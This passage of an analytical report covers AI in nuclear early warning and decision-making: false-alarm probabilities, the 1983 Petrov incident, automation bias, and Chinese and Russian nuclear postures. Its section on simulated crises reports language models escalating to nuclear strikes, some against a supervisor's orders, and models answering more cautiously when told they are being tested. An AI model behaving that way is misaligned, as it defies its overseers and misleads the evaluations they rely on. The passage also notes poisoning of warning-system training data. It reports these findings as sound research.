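This exceeds the one-in-five threshold at which striking first began to look better in the earlier crisis example, even though the intruder would have had only a conventional purpose in three cases out of four.

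Separate systems would reduce the problem but not remove it. If an enemy fighting a conventional war had little reason to intrude on the nuclear warning system, and did so only 2% of the time, innocent intrusions would be much rarer. But discovering an intrusion would be more frightening, because the chance of a nuclear attack would then rise to about 83%.

Leaders do not always assume the worst when their warning systems are attacked. In May 2024 a Ukrainian drone damaged a radar at Armavir, in southern Russia, that forms part of the country's nuclear warning system, but Russia did not treat this as the start of a nuclear attack. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, however, and Moscow could see who was responsible. It would have had more reason for alarm if the United States had disabled the radar during a direct war with Russia.

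Cyber intrusions are more ambiguous than drone strikes, because a spy who can copy data from a network can often shut it down too, and the victim may not be able to tell which the intruder intended. AI could add to the confusion, since an agent ordered to map an enemy's air defences might follow a connection into the enemy's nuclear warning system without its operators noticing. The operators would struggle to prove afterwards that they had not meant to enter the warning system, because showing what the software was built to do would also show the enemy how it got in.

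## AI in early warning and advice to leaders

Leaders can start a nuclear war if they wrongly believe that an attack has begun, even when their own forces could survive one. AI could make this mistake less likely by filtering out false alarms and giving leaders more time. It could also make them too confident in a warning that nobody has had time to check. Language models have often made nuclear threats in simulated crises, but these experiments are weak evidence of how the models would affect a real decision.

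### From the sensor to the leader

In the American and Russian warning systems, satellites report a launch within a minute or two, and radars can confirm it once the missile rises above their horizon. Officers at a warning centre compare the reports and judge whether an attack is under way. Staff then brief the leader on the options, and the leader's order goes to the crews. AI could help at every step, but people can test it much better at some steps than at others.

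| Step | What AI could do | How well people can test it in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect heat | Tell rocket flames from sunlight and fires | Fairly well, using recordings of real launches |
| Radars track objects | Tell missiles from satellites, debris and interference | Fairly well for a few missiles, poorly for a large attack with jamming |
| Officers combine the reports | Merge the data and estimate the chance of an attack | Poorly, since no large attack has happened |
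| Analysts judge the enemy's intentions | Summarise intelligence and flag unusual activity | Poorly, since the true intention may never become known |
| Staff prepare options | Draft plans and predict the enemy's response | Hardly at all |
| Crews receive the order | Route messages around damaged links | Fairly well, in exercises |

The last column applies criteria from *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025). Lin, who studies technology and security at Stanford University, considers AI less risky when people can compare its output with a known truth and have time to review it, when mistakes do little harm, and when companies already use something similar. The rest of the system should also be able to work without the AI, and someone should be able to prevent the worst results if it fails. Software that predicts when a part will wear out meets most of these conditions, while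 software that recommends a response during an attack meets almost none.

Governments may not have settled on a way to decide which uses of AI to allow. At a workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2025), participants knew of no process or metrics for assessing proposals to give AI a larger role in these systems. They worried more about outputs meant to support a rapid decision than about outputs that people have time to validate.

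### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer in a bunker south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched a missile. Within minutes it reported four more. The computer was using data from a new network of Soviet early-warning satellites, and it rated the warning highly reliable. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. Tension between the two countries was high because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

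Petrov reported a malfunction. He reasoned that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five, and he distrusted the satellites because they had only recently entered service. Staff who checked the satellite images could not see a rocket flame. The ground radars had detected nothing, though real missiles would not yet have come into view. Petrov later said he had thought the odds that the alarm was real were about even. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had reached a satellite at an unusual angle, and that the software had misclassified it as rocket flames.

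The Soviet software followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, although people often cite this case as a reason to keep AI out of early warning. A modern classifier trained on several years of recordings might well have recognised the glare. In the satellites' first years, though, there would have been few recordings to train it on, and it could have made the same mistake. The case is better evidence that both kinds of software can fail in conditions their developers did not foresee.

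Petrov helped because he knew things that were not in the satellite data, including how a first strike would probably look and how new the system was. His reasoning could still have been wrong, because a surprise attack on Soviet leaders might have begun with only a few missiles. A less sceptical officer would not necessarily have caused a war, since Petrov could not order a launch and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation.

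Lin draws a stronger warning from November 1979, when someone loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer. The tape imitated the data of a real attack, so he thinks an AI that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported one. That depends on where the AI got its data. In 1979 officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations and found that they had detected nothing. An AI could have detected the same mismatch only if it received data from those stations and not just from the central computer.

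### How much an alarm proves

An alarm's meaning depends on how likely an attack was before it sounded. If a is the chance of an attack on a given day, d the chance that the system detects a real attack, and f the chance of a false alarm on a day without one, the chance that an alarm is real is

(a × d) / [a × d + (1 − a) × f]

Suppose the chance of an attack is 1 in 10 million a day, the system detects 99% of attacks, and it gives a false alarm on one day in 100,000, or about once in 274 years. Only about 1% of alarms would then be real. The table shows how this share changes with the chance of an attack and the false alarm rate, with detection kept at 99%.

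| Chance of attack that day | Chance of a false alarm that day | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 50% |

Even if software cut false alarms tenfold, about ten out of eleven alarms in peacetime would still be false. Raising the detection rate for real attacks from 99% to 99.9% without reducing false alarms would barely help, because the chance that an alarm was real would stay at about 1%.

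A crisis changes the result far more. If leaders think the daily chance of an attack has risen to 1 in 10,000, an alarm from the original system is real about 91% of the time, even though the sensors are no better. This assumes that false alarms stay equally rare, but they may become more common because in a crisis the other side may put its forces on alert, jam radars and fire conventional missiles. If false alarms became ten times as common, an alarm would be real only about half the time, as the last row shows.

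The 1 in 10,000 figure is also a guess about the enemy's intentions, and AI could influence that guess long before any alarm. A program that summarised intelligence might misreport an exercise as preparations for war. If this convinced leaders that an attack had become a thousand times more likely, the error would outweigh any plausible improvement in the sensors.

Testers could not confirm a false-alarm rate as low as one day in 100,000 by watching an early-warning system work. To be 95% sure that the rate was no higher, they would need about 300,000 days, or more than 800 years, without a false alarm. They can replay old recordings through new software, but those recordings contain only the kinds of glare, faults and interference that have already happened.

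Real training data are also limited. Missile tests, space launches and conventional wars provide many examples of single rockets and some of larger salvos, but no training data exist for fighting a nuclear war, as AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out. Developers would have to simulate what an enemy government would do in the hours before a large attack, and how the attack would look while the attacker jammed radars and blinded satellites.

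### Gaining time and wasting it

Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the sensors need 10 minutes to confirm the attack, staff need 5 to analyse it and brief the leader, and the crews need 5 to receive the order and launch. The leader then has 10 minutes to decide. Software that cut the staff's work to 1 minute would raise this to 14. If the missile came from a nearby submarine and arrived in 10 minutes, the faster staff work would still leave the leader almost no time to decide.

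A leader could use the extra minutes to wait for radar data or to call the other government. But faster warning can also encourage risky policies. A state whose warning system had been too slow for launch on warning might adopt the practice if AI made it feasible. Its leaders would then have only minutes to make a decision that they could previously have put off until warheads had landed.

Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current AI systems could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis and amplify the blind spots in human thinking. On this view, a president who received twenty useful summaries from a program in five minutes could be worse prepared than one who spoke with a single good adviser.

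**Automation bias** is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft that their software had misidentified as missiles. The crews had very little time and had been trained to trust the system. FAS's *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that this kind of deference can reduce the person who makes the final decision to watching the software make it.

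If nearly every alarm is false, officers may learn to dismiss them and could ignore a real one. That mistake is less serious when a state's forces can survive an attack. Lin similarly argues that a state without silos would have less reason to launch on warning, so an error by its warning software would be less dangerous.

Opacity makes automation bias harder to correct. Lin explains that a machine-learning system stores what it has learned as a large set of numbers, which people generally cannot turn into rules they understand. An officer who doubts such a system's warning therefore has no reasoning to inspect, but can still look at the original images or telephone a radar station if the designers have kept those options available.

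An enemy might also try to deceive the software. The same FAS proposal describes how tampering with training data or feeding a finished system misleading inputs could distort its warnings. Another nuclear state would have little reason to fake an attack, because doing so might provoke a real strike on itself. It would have more to gain by hiding a real attack, or by causing so many false alarms that officers stopped believing the warnings. A third country or a terrorist group might still want to start a war between two other states. In a talk to Pugwash, *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Lin (2025) treats an adversary's use of AI to feed leaders disinformation as a separate problem from the risks of a state's own AI. A state that banned AI from its own warning system would still be exposed to forged videos or messages.

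*Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, names three factors that determine how dangerous a use of AI is: the role of humans, whether the AI becomes a single point of failure, and whether it favours attack or defence. In early warning, the last factor would include whether AI does more to disguise an attack or to detect one.

A program that combines satellite and radar data can be a single point of failure. Take the peacetime satellite alarm that has a 1% chance of being real. Suppose the radars detect 99% of attacks and falsely confirm only one satellite false alarm in 1,000. If the radars confirm the alarm, the chance that it is real rises to about 91%. If they detect nothing, it falls to about 1 in 10,000. Now suppose one program interprets both sets of data, and the flaw that causes a false satellite alarm also produces a false radar detection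 half the time. Radar confirmation then raises the chance that the alarm is real to only about 2%, but the officers' screens would still show two sensors agreeing.

### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an influential early test of how language models might behave in a crisis. Five models were put in charge of imaginary countries, with options that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack. All five showed some escalation, often through arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a 2025 study of 12 later models had similar results, including nuclear strikes launched against a supervisor's orders.

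In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) found much more nuclear use. He had three models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both players chose at the same time from 30 options, which ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They could announce one action and take another, and the simulation sometimes made a chosen action more extreme to represent an accident.

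At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. At least one side reached the level of threatening a strategic nuclear attack in 76%. The table gives the rates for each model.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | 64% | 29% | 36% |
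| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Each model played 14 times, counting both sides when it played against itself, so 7% is a single case. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from simulated accidents, although it had already chosen extreme actions. With so few games, the differences between the models are uncertain. Even if the games were independent, 12 cases out of 14 would be consistent with a true rate of about 57% to 98%.

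Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the two effects. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Nuclear threats and attacks made the opponent back down only about a quarter of the time.

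The scoring rules may explain much of this. On each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. The models could see the results of earlier turns, so they had evidence that escalation gained territory and restraint lost it. A real leader who used nuclear weapons over a border dispute might gain the territory but have their own country destroyed.

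*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) offers some support for this explanation. League and Dawson had models play two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute, and let them set their own goals and describe their moves freely. The countries avoided war, even after one received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear use followed. Others blame the training text, which contains much Cold War writing about threats and coercion. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which explanation is right.

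The largest recent test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), had no opponent and no score. It gave eight models 151 written scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended nuclear use less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. Across all models, the combined rate of threats and use was 31% when the country was North Korea and 10% when it was the United States.

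The answers also varied between runs. When the researchers asked a model the same escalation question five times, all five answers matched for only 43% of the questions. For 24%, the model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear response in others. A staff officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce very different advice.

Telling a model that it is being tested can change its answers. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were, on a scale from 0 to 100, to start a "full-scale war", a phrase that suggests conventional rather than nuclear war. Half of the prompts began with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". This sentence lowered every model's score, and the average fell from 20.7 to 7.3. A government that tested a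 model in an obvious way could therefore overestimate how cautious the model would be in use.

These experiments are weak evidence about advice in real systems. The models made the decisions in the games, while a real adviser's suggestions would pass through staff and commanders who could reject them. The researchers used general-purpose models without the secret intelligence, instructions and additional training that a military would probably provide. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and League and Dawson note that people in war games also tend to act more readily than real governments do. Human experts did take part in an earlier war game between China and the United States, where the models could be more aggressive than the experts, but the game had no nuclear options.

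The instability in the models' answers is more likely to carry over to a real crisis than any particular rate of nuclear use. It appeared even when only the order of the possible answers changed, and a crisis would change much more than that. A military could reduce it by asking the same question many times and reporting how much the answers varied, but a consistent model is not necessarily cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

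There is still a case for using these models before a crisis. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, argues that the Pentagon should use them to study how conflicts might escalate, while people keep control of launch decisions. Analysts would have months to question the results but no record of nuclear wars to check them against, so a model could help them identify possibilities more reliably than it could estimate how likely each one was.

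### What counts as human control

"Human control" can mean that a person approves a decision, that a person can verify the information behind it, or that people decide which options a leader sees. A state could have one of these safeguards without the others.

Lin imagines a fully automated system that processes the sensor data and gives the leader a confident recommendation to launch. The leader is formally in control because he or she makes the final choice, but has no other information to check the advice against. If such a system made 1,000 mistaken recommendations in exercises, and people under time pressure accepted 95% of them, they would stop only 50. If they had independent evidence that exposed 99% of the mistakes, and time to use it, they would stop 990. A telephone line to a radar station would therefore add much more protection than a second person reading the same screen.

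Checking a program's facts does not help if the best option never reaches the leader. A program might correctly report an attack and then list three ways to retaliate immediately, leaving out the option to wait for more information. Staff have always influenced leaders by choosing which options to present, but they can explain why they left something out, and a president can ask several of them. If every adviser relied on the same language model, their agreement could be as misleading as that of two sensors with a shared flaw.

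NTI (2025), a nuclear security organisation that interviewed 32 experts, raises the concern that keeping a human in the loop may be necessary but not sufficient, because AI can make the information people rely on less trustworthy. Lin prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control", which at least prompt people to ask what the human is supposed to do. He also thinks AI could strengthen control in some places, for example by flagging warning signs about people with access to nuclear weapons for human review, or by helping to confirm their identity from the way they walk.

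### From Lima to Shenzhen

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima on the need for what China's official account called "human control, instead of AI, over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired American general, cites the agreement as evidence of a growing international consensus. By August 2026, Jensen and colleagues counted China, Russia and the United States among seven of the nine nuclear-armed states that had made some kind of commitment to human control.

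The Lima statement was a political declaration, not a treaty, and it covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both countries could honour it while using AI to interpret warning data, estimate the enemy's intentions and list the options. Of the three safeguards, it included a person's approval of a launch, but not that person's ability to verify the warning or see every reasonable option.

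Donald Trump and Xi returned to the subject at a summit in Washington in September 2026. Xi urged that AI remain under human control, while Trump resisted new restrictions, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They did agree to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

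Bessent's version is broader than the Lima statement because it covers all military decisions. It is also weaker, because a person can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it and because his description did not single out nuclear weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. By late 2026, the two countries had therefore repeated the principle under a new American president without making it more precise.

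Lin argues that no state could verify an agreement to limit AI in nuclear command, because satellites cannot detect software and inspectors could not be sure what a computer was running. His argument is strongest for AI that helps find and destroy an enemy's weapons, since a state could gain an advantage by cheating. A promise to keep people in charge of launch decisions needs less verification, because most leaders have their own reasons not to let software start a war. The main exception is a government that fears an attack could kill its leaders before they can order a response.

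The same self-interest could support more specific rules. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. For example, China and the United States could each promise that no single program will interpret all its warning data, and that officers will always be able to check the original sensor readings. Neither could confirm that the other had complied, but keeping the promise would lower each country's own risk of acting on a false alarm.

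## China: retaliation under a no-first-use pledge

The danger of a false alarm depends partly on how a state plans to respond to a warning of attack. China has pledged no first use, meaning it will use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack. For decades it kept a small force and relied on attackers doubting that a first strike could destroy all of it. American progress in sensing and missile defence threatens a small force more than a large one. China is responding with more weapons and faster warning systems, but public evidence suggests that AI is at most a secondary reason for these changes.

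### Deterring an attacker through doubt

Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who oversaw China's early nuclear weapons programme, wanted only "the rudimentary means of counter strike". Wu Riqiang, a Chinese scholar of nuclear strategy, takes this to mean that Nie expected retaliation to be possible, not assured (*Certainty of Uncertainty*, 2013). Wu calls the underlying principle first-strike uncertainty, meaning the probability that a state that strikes first will suffer nuclear retaliation. He thinks the question for China is how much of this uncertainty is enough, rather than how many weapons are enough, as Cold War planners asked.

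Chinese crews created this uncertainty by moving and hiding their missiles. In peacetime they kept the missiles in underground facilities. If leaders received strategic warning (signs that an enemy was preparing to attack), the crews would drive the missiles to hiding places and later to launch sites. They could also wait underground until the attack was over, then bring the missiles out and fire. When they learned that a satellite was about to pass overhead, they stopped and covered their launchers.

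The arrangement had serious weaknesses. A launch unit for the DF-21, a medium-range missile, needed six vehicles, and crews could fire only from sites surveyed beforehand. They would also have had to fit the warheads, which the missile force stored separately. An attack without strategic warning could have caught them unready. Wu concludes that Chinese leaders accepted this risk because they valued political control of the weapons more than survivability.

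Wu also thinks uncertainty made both sides more cautious, since each knew its own weaknesses better than the other's. American planners would probably assume that any deployed Chinese missile worked, while Chinese leaders knew how many years a new force needed before it could launch on its own. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), Wu modelled a Soviet first strike on China in 1984 and American first strikes in 2000 and 2010. He found that Chinese retaliation was "far from assured", and infers that China sets a very low standard for effective deterrence.

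This history does not prove that doubt alone prevented an attack, because Moscow and Washington had other reasons for restraint. Wu also rejects the popular argument that China's force would survive because the United States failed to find Iraqi Scuds in 1991. He writes that American intelligence devotes far more peacetime effort to Chinese nuclear weapons than it did to Scuds.

### Why better sensors matter more to a small force

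If an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each launcher, a state with 50 single-warhead launchers would have about 5 left, and a state with 500 would have about 50. If better sensors raise that chance to 96%, the numbers fall to about 2 and 20. Assuming independent outcomes, the chance of losing every launcher rises from about 0.5% to 13% for the smaller force but stays close to zero for the larger one.

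Missile defence widens the gap between the small and large forces. The United States has enough interceptors to engage 11 targets at four shots each. If the attacked state used no decoys, they could engage both of the small force's surviving missiles, but only 11 of the large force's 20, leaving nine that no interceptor could be fired at.

A state with a large arsenal can therefore let its opponent know a lot about that arsenal. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their silos under arms control treaties. Wu says that from the Chinese perspective, such disclosure would weaken deterrence. Software that searches satellite images could reveal some of the same information without China's consent.

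CNA's *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (2023), an American review of Chinese texts, reports that many Chinese authors think China does not need as many weapons as the United States, provided that both countries remain vulnerable to retaliation. If the stronger side undermines the weaker side's ability to retaliate, however, they think the weaker side has to improve its forces, which leads to an arms race. Wu (2025), in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?*, reports that Chinese nuclear officials and experts still worry about American counterforce and missile defence, even after China has spent years expanding its nuclear arsenal.

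### Chinese experts on AI and deterrence

Some Chinese experts expect AI to weaken deterrence, while others think states can manage the problem. *Uncertainties*, a 2018 report by Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng for Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, contains both views. Saalman (2026) summarises the report in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Chen and Zhu argued that AI could weaken deterrence by making retaliation less credible, even if it did not make a disarming strike possible. They cited Chinese and Russian concern that the United States would use AI to track mobile launchers, and expected leaders to come under more pressure to strike first.

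Chen and Zhu also wrote that the instability was "not completely unsolvable". A threatened state could harden its silos, attack the enemy's sensors, or deceive the software that analyses their data. Better reconnaissance might even help governments that distrust each other, by giving leaders more reliable information about what the other side is doing. Hardening looks like the weakest of these remedies, given how accurate American warheads have become. Deception is more promising, but Chen and Zhu accept that such countermeasures could also increase mistrust and lead to accidental escalation.

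Saalman found similar hopes in a 2022 article by Zhang Dongdong of Dalian Maritime University, who thinks AI could make early warning more reliable and help inspectors check arsenals under arms control agreements. Lu Chuanying, a specialist in cyberspace governance, worries that leaders would doubt the output of an opaque system in an emergency. In *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence*, Cai of Fudan University argues that the effect of AI depends on wider conditions, including how power is shifting among the major states. Cai also thinks that these states' common interests, as well as nuclear vulnerability, help keep relations stable.

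Ding and Jiang (2025) are more pessimistic in a Chinese article on how American military AI affects stability between the two countries. They accuse the United States of letting AI spread from conventional to nuclear weapons, and think this could encourage pre-emptive nuclear strikes and an arms race. They want China to promote international rules while improving its own AI-enabled forces, though improving those forces could contribute to the arms race they fear.

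### The November 2025 white paper

None of these scholars sets policy. The Chinese government stated its official position in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), its first white paper on arms control in 20 years. The paper repeats the promise not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances" and describes China's nuclear capabilities as the minimum that national security requires. It also says that China is improving its early warning, command and control, ability to penetrate missile defences, rapid response and survivability. In *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, Rust (2025) interprets this as a tacit acknowledgement that China is expanding its arsenal to strengthen a defensive posture.

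Early warning and rapid response would add little to a force that planned to wait out an attack underground. The government does not mention launch on warning, but the list suggests that it wants at least the option. Whether launching on warning would break the pledge depends on when an attack is considered to have begun. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2015) describes a Chinese military text that allows nuclear use only after China "has confirmed an incoming nuclear attack". Under that wording, China could launch while enemy missiles were still in flight. But *Assuring Assured Retaliation* (Cunningham and Fravel 2015) classifies launch on warning as a first-use posture.

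The distinction would matter if the warning were wrong, because Chinese warheads would then be the first to explode. Even if missiles really were on their way, China might not know whether they carried nuclear warheads. In a war over Taiwan, for example, the United States might fire conventional missiles at the Chinese mainland.

Launching on warning would also require China to keep warheads on its missiles. It has perhaps 34 warheads deployed this way, so it could probably launch only a small part of its force on warning now. To launch more, its leaders would have to give up some of the control that Wu thinks they value. The white paper describes nuclear command as "highly centralized" under the Central Military Commission, the top military authority. Leaders this concerned about units acting without orders have good reason not to let software launch missiles.

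On military AI, the government writes that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control, without defining "relevant". Saalman notes that this returns to the wording of a paper China submitted to the United Nations in 2021, whereas the Biden–Xi statement of 2024 referred explicitly to nuclear weapons. The government's wording could cover more weapons, but it does not specifically require people to decide on nuclear use. China has also not endorsed a 2024 international declaration on military AI that emphasises human control over nuclear use. This is weak evidence of a change in policy, since a general paper on arms control need not repeat every earlier commitment.

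### Missed attacks and automated warning

Leaders who keep launch decisions to themselves may still automate the warnings they act on. *Fear of False Negatives* (Saalman, 2018) examines why China might do so. A false negative here is a real attack that the warning system misses. According to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, Saalman reviewed 904 Chinese technical texts on AI, whose writers were mainly concerned with preventing such misses. American military analysts paid more attention to false alarms.

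In another essay, *Impact Of AI On Nuclear Deterrence*, Saalman argues that AI appeals most to states with smaller arsenals and weaker early warning. China and Russia fear fast, stealthy American attacks that people might detect too late. A missed attack would also harm China more than the United States, whose submarines at sea would survive it.

As with sonar, a more sensitive system misses fewer attacks but produces more false alarms. For example, a system that makes one decision a day might miss about 2% of real attacks and give a false alarm about once in 87 years. In a standard model of detection, the readings with and without an attack form two overlapping bell curves. Under that model, making the system sensitive enough to miss only one attack in 740 would produce a false alarm about every two years. Better software could reduce both errors by moving the curves further apart, but a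 government that mainly feared a missed attack might use the whole improvement to increase sensitivity, leaving false alarms as common as before.

Saalman's concern fits the weaknesses that Wu describes, but the consequences would depend on what China missed. If it missed the enemy's preparations, it might not disperse its launchers or fit their warheads in time. If it missed the launch itself, it could lose the missiles in its silos. A false report of preparations would lead China to send launchers onto the roads, which might frighten the United States, but there would be time to recall them. If the false report were of a launch, China would have only minutes to discover the error.

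The 904 texts are limited evidence of how Chinese leaders would act. Engineers who work on detection naturally write about targets that are hard to detect, and Wu warns that even books by Chinese officers may reflect only the officers' own opinions. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, published by the Chinese military, is more relevant. The Jamestown Foundation reports that it emphasises rapid response and keeping land-based missiles on high alert, and contains very little about false alarms.

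According to a 2025 Jamestown Foundation analysis, China's movement towards launch on warning gives it more reason to process warning data with AI, though Chinese experts are still debating the dangers. The strength of that reason depends partly on which weapons China builds. More submarines at sea and more dispersed launchers would make a missed attack less disastrous, but with more loaded silos, China could lose more missiles by waiting.

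### What SIPRI found in Chinese weapons

Saalman's 2026 survey for SIPRI is a broad public account of where AI may have entered Chinese nuclear and related systems. China publishes little about its nuclear command, so she relied heavily on technical journals, media reports and military contracts. The table lists some of her main examples and the kind of evidence for each.

| Area | Use of AI | Evidence |
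|---|---|---|
| Radar | Recognising targets by combining data from several radars, in work begun in 2015 | Chinese newspaper |
| DF-26 missile | Pattern recognition that would help it hit moving ships | Inferred from the missile's purpose |
| Missile defence | Predicting the path of hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre on the way to their targets | Media report |
| H-6N and H-20 bombers | Possible help with combining sensor data and making quick decisions | Largely inferred |
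| Jilin-1 satellite | Identifying small objects with a reported precision of 95% | Media report |
| Uncrewed aircraft | Control software and collision sensors for swarms | Military contracts from 2020 |
| Large underwater drones | Research and development | Researchers' statements in the media |

The survey's summary lists several of these systems as though they already use AI, but the detailed entries are often more cautious. For the DF-26, Saalman writes only that AI "would" improve its precision. Most of the examples also concern conventional weapons or systems with both conventional and nuclear uses. One contract for an AI-based "early warning platform" was for detecting cyber threats, not missiles. Saalman found no mention of China's submarine-launched missiles in Chinese discussions of AI.

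Media reports cited by Saalman say that the Chinese military has used DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, for non-combat support, and that researchers have connected an experimental military AI to two commercial chatbots. Her survey includes no documented use of machine learning in Chinese decisions to launch nuclear weapons, but given China's secrecy, such uses may still exist. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, found little public information on such work in any of the five main nuclear states except the United States.

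### Why the arsenal is growing

Wu defines retaliation as assured if some weapons would survive and be fired even after an attack that came without warning. In 2013 he described four ways to achieve this and concluded that China did not meet the requirements for any of them. China has since made some progress on most of the four.

| Route to assured retaliation | China in 2013 | China in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
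| Many warheads | About 240 | About 620 |
| Very quiet submarines, with one always at sea | Noisy submarines | Reportedly continuous patrols, but submarines still fairly noisy |
| Silo missiles ready to launch on warning | Not kept on alert | 320 new silos and better warning, but few deployed warheads |
| Mobile missiles that keep moving | Usually in garrisons | More launchers, but most still in garrisons in peacetime |

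This pattern supports the view that China wants a more reliable second-strike capability. Defense Priorities (2022), an American think tank, attributes the build-up partly to American missile defence and nuclear doctrine. It thinks China wants to avoid American coercion, especially over Taiwan, rather than overtake the United States in numbers. Cunningham and Fravel warned in 2015 that threats to China's ability to retaliate could push it towards a larger force or launch on warning.

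Zhao (2024) distinguishes such technical drivers from political ones. If Chinese leaders also want a large arsenal because they think it will make the United States treat China with more respect, limits on American sensors and interceptors would not be enough to stop the arsenal's growth. Some American officials and scholars suspect that China wants to be able to fight a limited nuclear war, or even to strike first. The DF-26, a precise intermediate-range missile, could be used in a limited nuclear war, but its existence does not show that China has adopted a strategy of fighting one. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, observes that uncertainty about China's plans has encouraged worst-case assumptions.

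The new silos fit several of these explanations. They would give China more missiles to overwhelm American defences, and might also impress Washington. They could even be a hedge against AI, since silos do not depend on staying hidden and China would still have them if American software became able to track its mobile launchers. The timing does not rule out this motive, because Chen and Zhu raised the tracking problem in 2018, three years before outside researchers spotted the silo fields.

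But official statements give missile defence much more weight than AI. The white paper condemns Golden Dome by name, but lists AI with outer space and cyberspace among several technologies changing the balance between attack and defence. Rust notes that Chinese analysts have long cited American missile defence as a main reason to expand the arsenal. AI is more plausible as a partial explanation for China's interest in faster warning than for the number of warheads it is building.

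AI could still make the build-up harder to end. Wu thinks Chinese strategists are unlikely to see risk reduction as a shared interest until they believe their forces can survive a first strike. He wants Washington to reassure them by limiting its offensive and defensive weapons. Those limits might not be enough, though, because China could not easily verify a limit on the software that searches for its launchers.

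## Russia: guaranteed retaliation and automated launch

Russia has about seven times as many warheads as China, so destroying its weapons would be much harder. Its leaders worry more about a sudden strike that kills the people who could order retaliation, and about missile defences that stop the retaliation itself. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could transfer launch authority, in case its leaders were killed. Perimeter left the final decision to an officer, and no public evidence shows that Russia has since handed that decision to a machine. Experiments suggest that automating it might make Russian threats somewhat more effective, but only if opponents believed that the automated system was switched on.

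### Who could order the reply

Kristensen and colleagues trace part of Russia's nuclear modernisation to its leaders' long-held belief that American missile defence will one day undermine retaliation. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023) lists uses of AI that may add to this worry: American missile defences, satellites that track mobile missiles better, and swarms of drones that destroy command posts. In December 2021 General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's General Staff, included AI in the "security equation" that Moscow wanted to discuss with Washington.

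At present, a failure to deliver the launch order would reduce Russia's ability to retaliate far more than American missile defence would. Without a valid order, missile crews would not fire at all. Russia has about 1,600 warheads on deployed land-based and submarine missiles. If only 5% survived a first strike, 80 would remain, and American interceptors could engage only about 11 of them.

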